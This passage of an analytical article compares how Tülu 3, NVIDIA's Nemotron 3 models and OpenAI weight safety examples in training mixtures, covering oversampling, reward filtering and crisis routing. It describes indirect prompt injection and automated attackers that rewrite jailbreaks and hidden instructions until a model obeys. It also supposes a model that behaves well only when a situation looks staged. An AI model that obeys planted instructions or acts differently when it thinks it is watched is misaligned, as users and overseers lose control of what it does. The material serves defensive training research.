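The Allen Institute for AI published the complete list for Tülu 3 later that year. Of the 939,344 prompts used in supervised fine-tuning, 110,983 (11.8%) are about safety. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, another public dataset of safety prompts, supplied 50,000 each. The rest came from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline, some because they are harmful and others because nobody could answer them. Safety prompts slightly outnumber the 100,000 real conversations that the mixture takes from WildChat.

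When the institute's researchers left out the safety data, scores on most other skills stayed about the same. This supports the case for oversampling, although benchmark scores are a poor measure of false refusals in everyday use. The reinforcement-learning stage used about 30,000 prompts on mathematics and precise instructions, and none on safety.

### Nemotron 3

The most detailed recent disclosures come from the chip company NVIDIA, whose Nemotron 3 models come in three sizes, Nano, Super and Ultra. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a supervised fine-tuning blend of more than 18 million samples. Chat makes up 28.6% of it, code 20.7%, mathematics 14.8% and science 12.8%. The paper does not list safety data, and each unlisted dataset makes up less than 1% of the blend, which could still be as many as 180,000 samples.

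NVIDIA put together about 45,000 safety examples for Super. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a total of over 7 million samples, so the safety share was about 0.6% if NVIDIA used each example once. For Ultra, the largest of the three models, NVIDIA kept the 45,000 and added about 15,000 translated examples in each of six languages. The translations tripled the number of safety examples without adding new situations.

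NVIDIA gives no total for Ultra's mixture. The datasets with published sizes add up to about nine million examples, and 1.5% of those are safety examples. Several other datasets have no published size, so safety's share of everything collected must be lower than 1.5%.

The next table sets these shares beside the known base rates.

| Model | Safety share of supervised fine-tuning examples | Known base rate of such requests |
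|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Not published | Not published |
| Tülu 3 | 11.8% | Not published |
| Olmo 3, smaller reasoning model | About 4% | Not published |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Under 1% | Not published |
| Nemotron 3 Super | About 0.6% | Not published |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Under 1.5% of the examples collected | Not published |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT models | Not published | Suicide and self-harm 0.05% of messages, emotional reliance 0.03%, psychosis and mania 0.01% |

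No row has a number in both columns, so an outsider can't calculate how much any of these developers oversamples. The developers of open models may not know either, because anyone can download such a model and run it privately, and the developer never sees those requests. They can then match deployment frequencies only by using traffic from another product.

Tülu 3 probably oversamples safety prompts. They make up about 12% of its mixture, and it seems unlikely that as many as 12% of requests to a general assistant are dangerous or look dangerous. Super's 0.6% could be above or below the rate of such requests in deployment.

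OpenAI's figure allows a slightly better check for self-harm. If Super's users resembled ChatGPT's, a mixture of 7 million examples that matched the base rate of 0.05% would include about 3,500 on self-harm. NVIDIA would therefore be oversampling self-harm if it made up more than about 8% of the 45,000 safety examples. That is plausible, but the published totals don't break the safety examples down by subject.

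### Examples and tokens

A dataset's share of the examples can also differ greatly from its influence on training. Suppose a mixture contains one refusal of 300 tokens and one mathematical solution of 9,700. The refusal gets 3% of the weight if the developer averages the loss over all tokens, but half if the developer first averages within each response.

NVIDIA trained Super in two stages, first averaging the loss over tokens, which taught the model to reason, and then weighting every conversation equally. According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, training in a single stage had made the model markedly worse at tasks with long inputs and short outputs, and the second stage fixed this.

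Refusals and replies to people in crisis are usually short too, so they probably have less influence than the same number of longer examples would. Ultra's first stage of fine-tuning covered about 60 billion tokens. Even if its 135,000 safety examples averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would make up less than half a per cent of that.

### Where the safety data came from

NVIDIA took Nano's unsafe prompts from four public safety datasets, two covering harmful content and two covering jailbreaks, and balanced them with safe prompts. For Super, it added prompts meant to provoke over-refusal, demographic bias and the copying of copyrighted text. It also added *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an agent will read.

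Nano's chat prompts, by contrast, came from WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of real conversations with chatbots. Its ordinary data therefore resembles deployment more closely than its safety data does. If a model can learn to behave well only when a situation looks staged, it could learn to do so from this kind of mixture.

To produce the answers for Super, NVIDIA first used a set of classifiers to choose the kind of response each prompt needed, such as offering a helpline, refusing with a short explanation, or answering the harmless part of a request. A model then briefly reasoned in writing about why the request might be unsafe before giving the answer. This resembles the ethical reasoning that worked well in Anthropic's honeypot experiments, and it fits the view that what an example teaches matters more than how often it appears.

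For preference training, NVIDIA gave Nano's reward model a safe answer and an unsafe one for each harmful prompt, and a helpful answer and a needless refusal for each safe prompt. A model that refused everything would therefore score badly on the safe prompts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes these prompts only as safe, so they may not have been as close to the harmful ones as the matched examples that worked best for Xue and colleagues.

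### How developers set the other shares

NVIDIA chose the size of each Nano dataset by estimating how much data gave the best performance when the model trained on that task alone. This comes close to the learning-curve approach. Suppose the developer keeps adding examples of each task until another one makes no noticeable difference. With the same learning curve as before, the gain from one more example is a · c_g · n_g^(−a−1), and setting it to the same small value for every task gives

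share of task g ∝ c_g^(1/(a+1))

This is the earlier formula without the terms for frequency and harm, so a rare danger and an everyday request would get equal amounts of data if they were equally hard to learn.

Safety gets a small share even though such a rule ignores how rare dangerous requests are, possibly because measured safety stops improving early. Li, Yu and colleagues found that 2,400 examples changed refusals about as much as ten times as many did. But if the tests contain only familiar dangers, scores will level off before the model has learned to handle unfamiliar ones.

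Like the earlier formula, the rule ignores how training on one task affects performance on others. NVIDIA also repeated small datasets many times and large ones only a few, which risks overfitting to the small ones.

Tülu 3 describes a similar method: find the best mixture for each skill separately, combine the mixtures, and then adjust the result to help the skills that lag behind. This method tunes the mixture to a set of benchmarks, which is in effect a deployment distribution that nobody measured. If the set has five mathematics tests and one safety test, mathematics counts five times as much as safety.

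Code makes up 20.7% of Nano's blend, about five times the share of ChatGPT messages that concern programming. NVIDIA built the model largely for agents, and its users may write much more code than ChatGPT's users do, so the gap doesn't show that NVIDIA chose the wrong share. Cursor did match Composer's reinforcement-learning tasks to the most common uses of its product, but Cursor runs the product and can see what its users do.

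### Prompts that give no learning signal

Reinforcement learning departs from deployment frequencies for a reason that has nothing to do with danger. Suppose the model passes a prompt on a fraction r of its attempts, earning a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. It learns from the difference between each attempt's reward and the average, r. The average squared difference is

r · (1 − r)² + (1 − r) · r² = r(1 − r)

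The spread of rewards across a model's attempts at a prompt is largest when the model passes half the time. It is zero when the model always passes or always fails, because every attempt then earns the same reward. The Olmo 3 team dropped such prompts for this reason.

NVIDIA had Nano and Super write 16 responses to each prompt. The table shows how often all 16 would get the same reward.

| Pass rate | r(1 − r) | Chance that all 16 responses get the same reward |
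|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.003% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 85% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 98% |

Developers save a lot of computing time by dropping prompts like those in the last two rows. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes removing every task that the fine-tuned model passed on all attempts. NVIDIA kept the ratio between subjects fixed, but within each subject it moved from tasks with high pass rates to tasks with low ones as training went on. When progress stalled, it remeasured the pass rates and made a new schedule. Under random sampling, the model trained too much on easy tasks and learned the hard ones less well.

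How often a prompt appears in such a mixture depends on how difficult it is for the current model, so a mixture that began as a perfect copy of user traffic would soon stop matching it. This does little to weaken the case for matching, because the model had almost nothing left to learn from the missing prompts. Supporters of matching can also point out that variety still matters. NVIDIA found that training Super on one kind of task at a time severely degraded its performance on others, so it trained on all 21 of its environments together.

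For severe failures, however, filtering by pass rate can remove the prompts a developer needs. Suppose a model answers a particular suicidal message dangerously one time in a hundred. If the developer tries the message eight times, the model has a 92% chance of passing every time, in which case the developer will discard the message. A 99% pass rate is good enough for a mathematics problem but may not be for a message from someone in crisis, and the filter treats the two alike. The developer would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

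Another option is to make the prompts harder until the model fails more often. Nano's reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards had no safety tasks, but Super's had two safety environments, one to reduce over-refusal and one to train the model to resist jailbreaks. For the jailbreak environment, NVIDIA used an automated attacker to rewrite prompts against an early version of the model and kept the rewrites that often succeeded. This kind of adversarial training, which Redwood Research also used, moves the prompts further from what ordinary users type.

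NVIDIA had a different problem with Ultra. The training covered so many kinds of task that each supplied only a few samples per batch. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialised copies of the model, called *teachers*, and then trained the main model to match the relevant teacher on responses that the main model had generated.

One teacher model specialised in resisting indirect prompt injection, a danger for agents. Safety data made only of chats, like Claude 4's, would barely cover this danger. To create the teacher's training tasks, an attacker model rewrote each hidden instruction until a weaker model obeyed it. A specialist can train almost entirely on attacks without training the main model to treat every document as if it contained one. But the main model still learns from all the teachers, so developers have to decide how much of that training concerns attacks.

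The automatic check for these tasks tested whether the agent had carried out the attacker's instruction. An agent that did nothing would pass, so a developer using such a check also needs to reward the agent for finishing the user's task.

### Safety summaries and routing

Changing the mixture doesn't help when the information that makes a request dangerous is missing from the conversation. A question about medicine doses is harmless from most people but alarming from someone who described a suicide plan the week before. OpenAI addresses this problem with *safety summaries*, notes that carry context from one conversation to the next. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental-health experts advised on when to create a summary and how much earlier context to consider.

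In the odds formula, a summary changes the prior odds for one user, whereas oversampling changes them for every user. At the base rate, the message "I can't do this any more", with wording ten times as likely in a crisis, had about a 0.5% probability of coming from someone in crisis. Suppose 5% of messages from users with a relevant summary come from someone in crisis. The prior odds are then 1 to 19, and the probability for the same message rises to about 34%.

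OpenAI tested the update on hard cases in which the risk became clear only across several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% for threats to other people and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so the 39% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken summary would raise the odds for the wrong person. The summaries also don't replace training data, since OpenAI had to train ChatGPT to use them.

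In September 2025, OpenAI also announced that its system would switch a conversation to a reasoning model when it detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had picked. A false alarm then means a slower reply rather than a refusal, so by Elkan's rule the threshold for switching can be low.

Routing also changes the deployment distribution of the model that receives the conversations. The classifier in the earlier example would pass on about 105 of every 10,000 messages, and five of those would be real crises, a base rate of almost 5%. That is nearly a hundred times higher than the rate for ChatGPT as a whole. A training mixture with 5% crisis messages would therefore closely match what this model sees in deployment, although it would heavily oversample crises for the default model. The accuracy of OpenAI's real classifier isn't public, so the true rate could be quite different.

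### What the closed developers leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published a breakdown like Tülu 3's for any of their leading models. OpenAI did not disclose the share of crisis conversations, how many it trained on, or how often it repeated them. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not list what else was in the OpenAI mixture they modified.

Anthropic's researchers gave the number of tokens in the honeypot and advice datasets from their experiments, but not how much of either went into the mixture for a released Claude model. Cursor also doesn't give the share of each dataset in Composer's mixture.

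Even open developers don't release all their training data. NVIDIA's *Stage 1*, a public recipe for repeating Nano's supervised fine-tuning, uses only the released part of the original data. It names six collections, none of them labelled as safety data, and warns that the results will differ from the original model's. For Super, NVIDIA (2026) lists 153 training datasets, some of which are private. Outside researchers therefore can't simply rerun these mixtures with more or less safety data and compare the results.

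Companies have commercial reasons to keep their mixtures secret, and publishing red-team prompts could help attackers. Publishing only the share of each kind of example would carry much less of that risk. OpenAI has already published how often suicidal messages occur in ChatGPT. If it also published their share of its training mixture, outsiders could calculate how heavily it oversamples them.
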